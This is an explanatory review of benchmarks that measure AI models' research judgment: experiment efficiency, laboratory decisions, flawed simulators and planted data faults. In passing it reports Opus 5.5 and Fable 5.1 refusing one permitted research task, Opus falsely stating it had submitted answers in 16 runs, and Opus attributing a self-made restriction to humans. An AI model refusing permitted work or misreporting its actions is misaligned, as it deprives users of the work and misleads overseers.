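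Each run can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and must finish within 120 hours. Only one experiment can run at a time. After each submission, the Researcher sees a score on validation data, but the final result depends on separate test data that the Researcher never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature, then worked with the same Coder and under the same limits as the models, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The models had six attempts per task, and their scores are averages. This makes the comparison somewhat harder on the models, since their average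 attempt is measured against the best of about three human attempts.

The main result is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert reached a final score in 40 hours and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2x. Two runs rarely end on the same score, so the comparison uses the worse run's final score. It counts the worse run's whole budget as its time, and counts the better run's time only until it first reached that score.

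Comparing a model with an expert works badly when the model is far from the expert's level. A very weak model may never reach the expert's first score, and the comparison leaves out anything a very strong model achieves beyond the expert's best. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest to it in release date. They then convert the result to a multiplier relative to the experts, so a model twice as efficient as a reference that is itself 1.3 times as efficient as the experts would have a multiplier of 2.6.

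### Faster progress, but similar results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows a selection. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best human attempt gets 1.

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
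| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. Of these models, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1, so the evidence that the others beat the experts is weaker. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including computing, compared with $9,123 for a human run.

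Until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no such acceleration.

The two trends are compatible because progress within a run usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 on the scale in 10 hours and 1.0 in 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25x, while one that finishes at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1x. The second model's final score is only 11% higher, but its multiplier is four times as high. Similarly, from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold while the final score rose about 60%.

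Which trend matters more depends on what a laboratory needs. If computing time limits how many experiments it can run, a Researcher that makes the same progress in less than half the time is very valuable. A laboratory that cares mainly about the best result from 40 hours would see a much smaller improvement. The 3-month figure correctly measures efficiency, but it does not mean that models' research results are getting twice as good every three months.

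Forecasters care about the multiplier because better taste has the same effect as more computing power for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The probability that improvements in taste alone would keep AI research accelerating then rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that abilities TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as those it does.

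### How well the result holds up

The biggest statistical weakness is that there are only eight tasks. A model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the average depends heavily on which tasks the designers chose. Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in the figure for any one model. Because the tasks are secret, other researchers can't easily judge how representative they are.

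Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight tasks. If that task is excluded for everyone, including the experts, Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.25 and its interval is still above 1.

The trend held under many changes to the method, including comparing every model directly with the experts and leaving out the two newest models. Under every change, the median estimate of the recent doubling time was between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Cutting the runs short has a larger effect, lengthening the doubling time but barely changing the order of the models. The exact date of the acceleration is uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data, the break fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the samples.

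Dividing the work between two models could have hindered the Researcher, since it never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80x alone and 0.84x with a separate Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. They also audited the runs for cheating and found none in the submissions that counted for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0.

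The budget does not count thinking, so a Researcher can generate unlimited tokens while its experiments run. Opus 5.0 became more efficient as its reasoning effort increased. In one variant, it had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, which are good research habits. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as in the standard setup, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Part of what TasteVal calls taste may be a tendency to reason more in order to use less of the budget on experiments.

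### What an efficiency score depends on

Each TasteVal task sets a fixed goal, and an agent gains nothing by discovering that the goal is wrong. In the compound study, whoever raised gene activity fastest would get the highest multiplier, even if cell survival was what mattered.

Feedback is also unusually good. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, has little noise, and uses validation data from the same source as the test data. To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that described the goal only loosely and withheld the scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14x to 0.057x, though with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts did not attempt these versions and would probably have slowed down too, so 0.54x likely understates how Opus 5.0 compares with experts in the same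 conditions. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

A clear score also favours steady improvement over new ideas. Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature to classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most of the less efficient runs tuned an existing recipe, while the more efficient ones more often combined several known methods. None of the models' submissions contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so the tasks may offer little reason to invent anything, or 40 hours may be too short.

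TasteVal also gives one score to the whole run, so it can't show whether a model chose good experiments or drew good conclusions from ordinary ones. The transcripts suggest that a model can be better at one of these than the other. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that the models are worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant, even though several have higher multipliers.

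Jaffe and Sherburn separately tested one part of the skill, which is predicting an experiment's result. They showed models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, along with the earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict each score. This ability is directly connected to information gain, because an experiment is hardly worth running if the Researcher can already predict the result. Guessing that the score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.61, relative to the usual change between experiments. Random variation alone would produce an error of at least 0.21. The best models' errors are about halfway between these two values.

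One of Murphy's comparisons could separate design from interpretation more fully. He has the same language model make predictions from two sets of data, one from experiments it chose itself and one from experiments chosen by his information-gain software. Any difference in accuracy must then come from the choice of experiments. A version of TasteVal could similarly have one model interpret results from several Researchers, but the separation would never be complete, because each new experiment depends on how the Researcher understood the last one.

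Finally, scoring efficiency requires experiments that are practical to repeat many times. TasteVal's main results come from more than 900 model runs, each with its own series of experiments. Few laboratories could do anything similar with living cells, which can take weeks to grow. Gamow's LabBench instead compares models' choices with decisions that real laboratories made.

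## Do models make the decisions that real laboratories made?

Laboratories record what they found and what they did next, and a benchmark designer can turn such a record into a test. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) did this in *LabBench* with 20 decisions from drug discovery and genomics. They work for Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce such tasks for partners. Gamow's LabBench is separate from LAB-Bench (2024) and LABBench2 (2026), two broader collections of biology research tasks.

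Each task begins at a point where the laboratory had to make a decision. The agent receives the records that existed then, without the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and has to commit to a next step. The agent isn't told which evidence matters. The marking scheme has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task, 406 in all, based on what the laboratory decided.

Biologists checked every task, and the designers reworked any task that a model passed trivially. The scores therefore measure performance on hard decisions rather than on a typical week of laboratory work.

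### Interpreting and choosing

Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria (95% interval: 34 to 48) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33 to 49), although Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. Grok 4.7 met 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 met 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4%. Gamow's announcement includes no score for human biologists, so it is hard to tell how far 40% is from expert performance.

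All five agents missed the same 182 criteria, and all five met only 31. The agents met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something is, such as what a measurement represents, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Opus met 9% of the 70 criteria that Gamow classes as experiment design, and Astra met 3%. Without those 70, Astra's overall score would have been about 49%.

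The gap is large, but it may depend on only a few decisions. Each task has 20 to 22 criteria, so the 61 criteria from design tasks must come from three tasks. The other 17 tasks involve analysing or reviewing evidence. A single decision can also determine whether a model meets several criteria within a task, so the 13 failures could come from a handful of wrong rankings. Gamow's summary that agents interpret but "don't choose" is too strong, because Astra met 52% of the 23 criteria that Gamow labels core decisions.

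### The decisive experiment, ranked second

In one drug-response task, a laboratory compared four treatments that kill cells. Within 15 minutes, one compound triggered far more activity than the others in genes controlled by NF-κB, a group of proteins that respond to stress and infection. This activity might be how the compound kills cells, or it might be a side effect in cells dying for another reason. The records didn't contain enough evidence to determine which explanation was correct.

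An obvious test is to block NF-κB and see whether the cells still die. Four of the five agents designed a test of NF-κB's role but ranked it second, whereas the laboratory's answer put it first. The order matters because experiments on living cells can take weeks, and if NF-κB turns out not to cause the deaths, any work that assumed it did is wasted. The test should also have a high expected information gain, since either result would count strongly against one of the explanations. A careful scientist might still want to repeat the original measurement first, especially if that was cheap. On the ranking criterion, an agent that designed the right test but put it second scores the same as one that never proposed it.

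Reilly and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra the same task with one added sentence: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

They repeated this with four other core decisions that every agent had got wrong. Astra got all five right with a hint, and its average score on the five tasks rose from 33% to 64%. The gains varied widely, and its score on a task about choosing conditions for preparing DNA rose only from 35% to 40%.

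In that task, the laboratory was deciding how to use Tn5, an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments for sequencing. One option gave fragments mostly around 210 base pairs long, with few long ones. The other had a higher peak length, 238 base pairs, but also a broad shoulder of fragments extending past 1,000, which meant some DNA was still uncut. The laboratory chose the first option, and all five agents chose the second. When Astra was given the hint to judge the whole size distribution, it switched to the laboratory's choice but gained only about one criterion out of 20. An agent can therefore get the main decision in this task wrong and lose very little of its score.

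### What a hint supplies

The hint study was designed to check that the tasks could be solved, and it does this fairly well. Each hinted task was run only once, and some answers might have changed on a second attempt even without a hint. But all five agents had originally failed these decisions, so five successes out of five are unlikely to be luck.

Reilly and colleagues also conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably recall it. This is clearly true of the biology in the drug-response task, since most of the agents had already designed the experiment. But recognising that the cause-or-bystander question should come first is a large part of the judgment the task is supposed to test. The hint supplied this, so Astra only had to work out which experiment fitted the description.

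Psychologists have found something similar in people. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* describes a well-known study by Gick and Holyoak, who asked participants how to destroy a tumour. Some had first read a story about a general attacking a fortress, which contained the idea they needed: forces can converge on a target from several directions. Participants struggled to use the story unless someone told them it was related. *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving* also reports that people rarely made the connection before a hint. A scientist choosing the next experiment usually has nobody to point out which knowledge is relevant.

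The hints don't show that the laboratory's choices were correct either, because whoever wrote them knew what the laboratory had decided. A hint to prefer longer fragments might have moved an agent towards the other Tn5 condition just as easily. A more informative test would have someone who hadn't seen the answers write one piece of general advice, such as "put first the experiment whose result would most change your plan", and add it to all 20 tasks. If scores rose as much as they did with the hints, the weakness would be real but easy to fix with a better prompt.

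Gamow has a commercial interest in these findings. A finding that models do badly but seem close to doing well is a good advertisement for a company that can produce more such tasks "at scale". The tasks are also private, like TasteVal's, so outsiders can't check the criteria.

### Decisions taken from published papers

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) builds tests from 30 published neuroscience papers. GPT-5-Pro converted the papers into trees that branch from a topic into subtopics, each with its studies and results. Some subtopics become available only after the agent has explored others, since it makes little sense to study an effect's mechanism before establishing that the effect exists. A second model checked the trees' logic, and then people reviewed them.

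The agent begins with the topic and proposes a subtopic in its own words. Software compares the meaning of the proposal with the subtopics in the paper and accepts it if one is similar enough. If none is, the agent gets a hint and tries again. The hints become more specific, and the fourth names the step. The agent chooses a study in the same way. It then sees the paper's result and decides whether to repeat the study, explore another subtopic or write its conclusions.

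GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting did best, exploring 35% of the subtopics and scoring 0.295 for its conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored 26% and scored 0.164. All the models date from 2025.

For each of the paper's conclusions, the conclusion score multiplies the agent's accuracy by the share of the supporting results that it saw. Accuracy is 1 if the agent states the conclusion correctly, 0.6 if it gets part of it and 0 otherwise. An agent that states a correct conclusion after seeing two of the four relevant results gets half credit. This prevents an agent from earning full marks by reciting a paper it remembers, but memory could still help it choose where to look. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training data ended, though with only 30 papers, the newer ones may also have been harder.

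The share of subtopics explored is an imperfect measure of how well an agent chooses. Because the fourth hint gives away the next step, an agent that makes poor proposals but keeps going can explore as much as one that chooses well, unless it runs out of turns. Low figures may therefore mean that agents stopped too early. The software also rejects good questions that the paper's authors didn't pursue.

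Cui also replaced some results with plausible false ones. When models judged the validity of these statements in isolation, many were right only about half the time. During an investigation, an agent might repeat the study after fewer than half of the false results. Cui takes this as evidence that long investigations erode critical judgment. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no question, while an agent that never repeats a study catches no false results. The agents also repeated studies much more often after false results than after true ones, so they could still tell them apart to some extent.

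### A plan and its correction

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses records of AI agents' mistakes. Over about six months, senior researchers supervised agents on 26 computational projects, ranging from solving equations to tracking cells in microscope images, and corrected the agents' plans when necessary. Each of the benchmark's 248 cases pairs an agent's original plan with one based on the correction. A model reads the project record as it stood before the correction and chooses between the two plans without knowing which is which. Recognising the better plan should be easier than coming up with it.

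| | Correct with the project record | Correct with the two plans alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Researchers new to the projects | 73.4% | not tested |

When given the record, four of the five models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The models in the table used medium reasoning effort, and the best result at any setting was 63.5%, from Astra. But Sun and colleagues deliberately kept cases on which these same models' responses varied, and dropped nearly all the one-sided ones. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models choose badly in ordinary research. The gap between models and people might also differ on the dropped cases.

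Every model did worse after reading the record, although Astra's drop could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues point out that the record includes the original agent's explanations as well as its data, and some of those explanations are wrong.

In one project, an agent was fitting a cloth simulator to recordings of real cloth. It had fixed four of the six physical parameters at zero, and its best values for the other two were always at the edge of the search range. The agent planned to search that range more finely. The senior researcher told it to fit all six parameters, because nobody had measured the four fixed ones and found them to be zero. Opus chose the agent's plan both times and called the zeros a "human-authorized restriction", though the agent had introduced them itself. Astra chose the researcher's plan both times when it saw only the two plans, but neither time when it also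 had the record.

The human participants were 13 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who worked from the same records and could ask an AI assistant for explanations. The default assistant was GPT-5.6 Terra, the weakest of the five models when it chose alone. With its help, people still chose the corrected plan in almost three quarters of cases, so the records don't inevitably mislead a reader.

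Asking the models to reconsider helped only a little. Their average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after one review and fell to 42.3% after a second. In the second review, they corrected 264 wrong choices but switched away from 305 right ones.

Astra was much better at cases that involved a suspicious result (72%) than at planning experiments (56%) or keeping them focused on the research question (55%). This resembles Gamow's finding that agents interpret evidence better than they choose what to do next.

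### Whether the recorded decision was right

A laboratory's choice may have been arbitrary or mistaken, and benchmark designers who know how a project turned out may write criteria that nobody could have met at the time. One case in Sci∏vot shows how hindsight can enter an answer key. A small language model had scored zero on 480 attempts at coding problems, and the agent planned to test a larger one. The senior researcher told it to keep the small model and find more suitable problems. A later audit revealed that the marking software had failed to extract the model's answers from its output. The benchmark's "correct" plan includes fixing this fault, so it is better than the researcher's advice.

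Sun and colleagues can reasonably reply that a careful reader could have found the faulty code, since it was already in the record. Regrading after the fix recovered 70 correct answers, but the project still lacked problems at the difficulty levels it needed.

Even without hindsight, experts' choices are an imperfect standard. Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, note that chemists often choose from many viable compounds, so the ones they pass over aren't necessarily worse. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, showed that experts' habits can be unhelpful. They trained one algorithm on reactions chosen by people and another on reactions chosen at random. According to *Chemists show how bias can crop up in machine learning algorithm results* (2019), the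 algorithm trained on random reactions was better at finding ways to make compounds called vanadium borates. A benchmark that rewarded agents for choosing the same reactions as the chemists would also have rewarded the chemists' bias.

In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 13,271 decisions from the code histories of 599 AI papers. By the end of those histories, researchers had replaced 12.1% of the decisions and abandoned another 11.5%. A dropped decision wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a good experiment may show that an idea should be abandoned. But a benchmark built from a single point in each history would treat the decisions that lasted and the ones that didn't as equally correct.

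Their work also contains evidence that recorded decisions are not arbitrary. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was given the first decision in a project and predicted the next one, and a language model scored the prediction's similarity to the real decision out of four. The average score rose from 1.26 to 1.70 when Gemini was also given lessons drawn from the histories of other projects. Those lessons would hardly have helped if researchers chose at random. However, shared habits are predictable whether or not they are good, as the chemists' choices illustrate.

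The main argument for using records is realism. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built 149 tasks from changes scientists had made to published laboratory procedures on Benchling, a software platform for biology. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on real user requests, credits this method with taking its tasks from practice instead of inventing them. Scientists change procedures to suit their reagents, instruments and earlier results, which someone writing an exam question could easily leave out.

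Sivakumar and colleagues tried to remove arbitrary changes by having at least two PhD scientists review each task and keeping only those rated highly. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes this work as separating "idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning". Benchling, like Gamow, has a business interest here. R&D World reports that Benchling is exploring how to turn drug companies' experimental histories into tasks that improve models.

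Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did relatively poorly on tasks that depended on an expert's sense of the "best" approach. They may lack practical knowledge, or they may have lost credit for defensible answers, since these are the tasks where several approaches are most likely to be defensible. Expert review does not fully settle the question, because a reviewer who sees the recorded answer may find it sound without comparing it with the alternatives.

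A better check is to give outside experts the same evidence without the answer. The human baseline in Sci∏vot does this, and in 66 of the 248 cases its participants preferred the plan that the senior researcher had rejected. Some of those choices were probably mistakes, but in other cases both plans may have been reasonable. Biologists from other laboratories could check Gamow's 13 ranking criteria in the same way. If they also put the NF-κB test first, the agents' failure would be hard to dispute, but if they disagreed with each other, that criterion would mostly measure agreement with one laboratory.

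## Do models notice when their data or tools mislead them?

A well-chosen experiment can still mislead if the instrument, simulator or data is faulty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny focused on how A-Lab had identified what it made, since its success depended on trustworthy measurements.

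In real research, often nobody knows that a fault exists, so records of past decisions are a poor test of whether an agent should have caught it. Benchmark designers therefore plant faults themselves. SciResearch-Eval, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory released in November 2026, has them in a simulator, and OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro has them in data.

### A simulator with missing physics

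Weston and colleagues give agents a routine laboratory problem. A plate of unknown material is hot on one face and cools to the air on the other. The agent has to find how easily heat flows through the material (its conductivity), how much heat it stores, and how fast it loses heat to the air. Laboratories usually do this by heating a sample, recording its temperature, and adjusting a simulator's settings until its temperatures match the measured ones. They then report the best-fitting settings as the material's properties.

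That last step works only if the simulator includes all the physics that matters. Suppose the plate contains a glued joint that slows the heat, but the simulator assumes a single solid piece. The fit can still match the data by lowering the conductivity of the whole material. In one of the benchmark's examples, the best fit looked almost perfect, but its conductivity was 12% too low. The only clue was in the small differences between the simulated and measured temperatures. They formed a pattern, whereas random noise would have scattered them evenly, and they reached about 25 times the size of the noise.

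The agent sees the results of one experiment and can design up to four more, choosing the heater's power, the length of the experiment and the positions of the thermometers. It can also run the simulator and fit it to the data, within a computing budget. At the end, it reports each property with a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value, and predicts the result of a hotter, longer experiment that it can't run. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so the designers know its properties exactly.

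In some tasks, the physics is right but the data are too weak to separate the three properties, or the simulator's steps in space and time are so coarse that numerical errors look like real effects. In others, the simulator leaves out something real: a joint, a conductivity that changes with temperature, heat radiating from the front, or heat escaping through the sides. Some tasks combine coarse steps with missing physics, so an agent fails if it fixes the first problem it finds and then trusts the simulator. Other tasks offer a choice of simulators, of which either one or none is right.

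About 30% of the tasks are controls in which nothing is wrong. Without them, an agent could score well by distrusting every simulator and reporting very wide ranges.

### Scoring a stated range

Each range gets an interval score, for which lower is better:

IS = (u − l) + 40(l − y)₊ + 40(y − u)₊

Here l and u are the ends of the range and y is the true value, all as base-10 logarithms, so that errors are measured relative to the size of the property. The ₊ sign means negative numbers count as zero. The score is the range's width plus a penalty if the range misses the true value, equal to 40 times the distance between them.

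The table works this out for a true conductivity of 0.70.

| Range reported | Width | Distance missed | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | 0.602 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80–1.75 | 0.340 | 0.058 | 2.66 |
| 1.15–1.25 | 0.036 | 0.216 | 8.66 |

The range 1.15–1.25 is nearly as narrow as 0.68–0.72, but it scores about 350 times worse because it misses. The very wide range 0.35–1.40 scores far better than either range that misses.

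Because of the factor of 40, an agent gets its best average score by reporting the range it really is 95% sure of. Raising the top of a range slightly always adds to its width, but reduces the penalty by 40 times as much when the truth lies above the range. These effects balance on average when the truth has a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of lying above. The same is true at the bottom, which leaves a 95% chance that the truth lies inside.

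Weston and colleagues also report coverage, which is how often the stated ranges contain the true value. An honest agent's coverage should be about 95%. A precise agent and a vague one can both reach 95%, so the interval score is also needed to tell them apart.

Before any language models were tested, simple programs ran on a separate set of practice tasks. A program that knew the true physics had an interval score of 0.009, one that followed careful rules had 0.018, and one that simply fitted the supplied simulator had 1.54. The tasks are therefore solvable without knowing the true physics in advance, and the score separates careful from careless work.

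### Confidently wrong

Nine language models attempted 93 new tasks three times each, using their providers' default settings. All nine did well on the controls, with median interval scores of 0.010 or less. The current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra also handled weak data, coarse steps and choosing the right simulator from a list, with coverage of at least 95% in each case.

The results were very different on the 38 tasks where the simulator lacked real physics and no correct alternative was on offer:

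| | Coverage | Interval score | Named the missing physics | Ran a gentle-heating experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 | 66% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 | 25% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 | 14% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 1.39 | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 1.43 | 14% | 31% |
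| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 | 0% | 3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 1.76 | 0% | 28% |

For seven of the nine models, the stated 95% ranges contained the truth between 20% and 62% of the time. An agent that always reported a range from half its best estimate to twice that estimate would score 0.60 if the truth always fell inside, which is better than any of the seven (lower scores are better). On the controls, 0.60 would be at least 60 times worse than these models' scores, so an agent needs to know when to doubt its estimates to do well on both kinds of task.

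Fable and Astra did not succeed by giving vague answers. Astra's ranges were about as wide as Opus's or narrower, but its typical estimate was off by about 0.2%, compared with about 17% for Opus.

The faulty simulators still made good predictions. In every task with missing physics, the result of the hotter, longer experiment fell within the ranges that the current Claude models and Astra gave. A benchmark that scores predictions, as BoxingGym mostly does to measure what agents have learned, would have passed nearly all of these runs. Good predictions may be enough for a laboratory that only wants to forecast the temperature of this plate. But an engineer who used the reported conductivity to design something else would be working from a wrong number, and the stated range would give no sign of the error.

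### Naming a fault and correcting for it

Opus and Astra judged whether each agent's written conclusions named the missing physics, without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 98% of the conclusions, though nobody checked their verdicts against human ones. The interval scores don't depend on any judge.

Naming the fault helped but did not guarantee that a model's range contained the truth. When Opus named the fault, its ranges contained the truth 77% of the time, well short of 95%. Astra's did so 100% of the time when it named the fault and 82% of the time when it didn't. The clearest example of accurate ranges without naming the fault comes from the tasks where heat escaped through the sides. Astra named this fault in only 1 of 33 runs, yet its ranges contained the truth 85% of the time. A rubric with points for identifying the problem would have given Astra almost none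 of those points on these tasks and overrated some of Opus's wrong answers.

Astra designed experiments in which the physics missing from the simulator hardly mattered. In one task, the material's conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator assumed that it stayed constant. The task asked for the conductivity at room temperature, while an experiment with strong heating measures that of hot material. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the difference nearly disappears, and reported the true value, 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus heated the sample strongly every time and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Extending a straight line through its two fits to zero heating would have given 0.71.

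The same approach works for other faults. A short experiment can end before much heat reaches the sides, and an agent can use thermometers inside the plate to locate a joint and then measure the material on either side of it. Astra then ignored the data that the simulator couldn't explain. It based 96% of its answers on a single experiment, typically one in which the remaining mismatch between the simulator and the data was only 1.4 times the noise. Opus usually combined several experiments, and its typical mismatch was 21 times the noise.

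Running a gentle experiment helps little if the agent then mixes the results with bad data. Sonnet 5.5 ran one in 48 of its 114 attempts, but in 37 of those 48 it based its answer on data that the simulator did not fit. Its coverage in the 48 attempts was 49%, slightly below its overall coverage.

### What hints changed

Weston and colleagues tried adding advice to the prompts of the three Claude 5.5 models. In one version, they warned that the ranges from a fit assume a correct simulator, and told the agent to estimate the possible error and widen its ranges to match. This made no detectable difference to any of the three. Widening a range by the right amount requires a rough estimate of the simulator's error, and the models underestimated that error. When Opus missed, its stated range was usually narrower than its error.

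Another version told the agent to follow Astra's strategy of looking for conditions in which the simulator is accurate, such as weaker heating, shorter times or different thermometer positions, then checking the fit and using only those data. Opus's interval score improved 2.5-fold, Haiku's 1.8-fold and Sonnet's 1.6-fold. Coverage rose by only 4, 7 and 0 points respectively. The estimates moved closer to the truth, but the ranges also narrowed, so they missed the true value almost as often as before.

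The advice worked best where following it took a single action. For conductivity that changes with temperature, it raised Opus's coverage from 73% to 98%. For a glued joint, coverage rose only from 77% to 80%, and for heat escaping through the sides it fell from 35% to 32%. The advice mentioned shorter times and thermometer positions, but the agents mostly turned the heater down.

Weston and colleagues had written this hint after studying Astra's runs on the same tasks, which could have made the hint look more effective than it was. They therefore registered a plan in advance and repeated the comparison on 63 new tasks. The improvements were similar, at 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold, and coverage again barely changed.

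In Gamow's LabBench, a one-sentence hint was enough for Astra to get five difficult decisions right. Agents there only had to state a decision, while here they had to carry out the strategy and interpret the results. Advice about what a good scientist would do seems to help less when the agent has to adapt it to a fault it hasn't fully understood.

### What more reasoning changed

The default settings differ in how much the models reason, and this accounts for a large part of the gap. Opus improved dramatically at higher settings:

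| Opus 5.5 setting | Coverage | Named the missing physics | Median output per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (medium) | 62% | 35% | 3,500 tokens | $0.14 |
| High | 76% | 65% | 5,100 tokens | $0.28 |
| Extra high | 97% | 92% | 47,200 tokens | $1.54 |
| Maximum | 93% | 93% | 75,700 tokens | $2.96 |

At the extra-high setting, Opus was no longer statistically distinguishable from Astra at its default. So 62% fairly describes what a laboratory gets from Opus at its default settings, but it is a poor measure of what Opus can do. The dip at the maximum setting comes mostly from runs that used up their token limit and never submitted an answer. In 16 of the 33 such runs, Opus stated that it had submitted one. When Weston and colleagues doubled the limit for those runs, coverage rose to 99%.

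Opus improved mostly by working out which of its existing data to trust and by stating ranges that better reflected its uncertainty. At its maximum setting, it ran gentle experiments in only 18% of attempts. Astra instead produced better data to begin with, and reached 94% with about 3,300 tokens. At the closest token count, Fable reached only 80%.

More reasoning doesn't help every model. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, nearly as many as Opus at maximum, but its coverage was 38%. Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse Glimmer showed no detectable gain at their highest settings, although Sonnet 4.5 and Muse barely reasoned more at those settings.

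### How far the heat results reach

Weston and colleagues limited SciResearch-Eval to one physical problem so that they could trace each failure to a known cause and then change that cause. They argue that recognising a wrong simulator and choosing measurements that avoid its errors is a general skill. The work they cite gives this some support. In one study, coding agents built simulations of physical systems and submitted fits with systematic errors in their own data. Other studies found that language models give overconfident ranges for numerical questions. But Astra's solution, gentle heating, depends on knowing how heat behaves, so a model might not find the equivalent in a field it knows less about.

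The benchmark also has no human baseline, so Opus's 62% may be better or worse than a typical laboratory's performance. Some scientists would presumably make this error too, since statisticians were warning modellers about it long before language models existed.

The newer tasks give the agents some warning, since the prompt asks for ranges that reflect "any inadequacy of the supplied model". The older tasks with missing physics have no such warning, yet coverage on them was similar, at 58% for Opus compared with 66% on the comparable newer tasks. The agents seem to need more than a general reminder, but the benchmark provides little evidence of how often they would suspect a tool that everyone around them treats as reliable.

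### Confounds planted in genetics data

An agent can often test a suspicious simulator with a new experiment, but it has to judge a dataset that someone else collected as it stands. GeneBench, a set of 103 genetics problems, and its successor GeneBench-Pro contain simulated data with planted errors, confounds and selection effects. The prompt states which quantity to estimate but not how to estimate it. For *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) dropped three of the original problems because of fatal flaws, substantially redesigned 54 and added 29, for a total of 129.

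One problem uses an invented disease gene, DRX1. A child can have the disease only if both parents are carriers, and then the chance is one in four. The agent receives screening results and must estimate how likely an adult of African ancestry is to be a carrier despite a negative test. It must then estimate the risk of an affected pregnancy if the partner comes from a given list of people.

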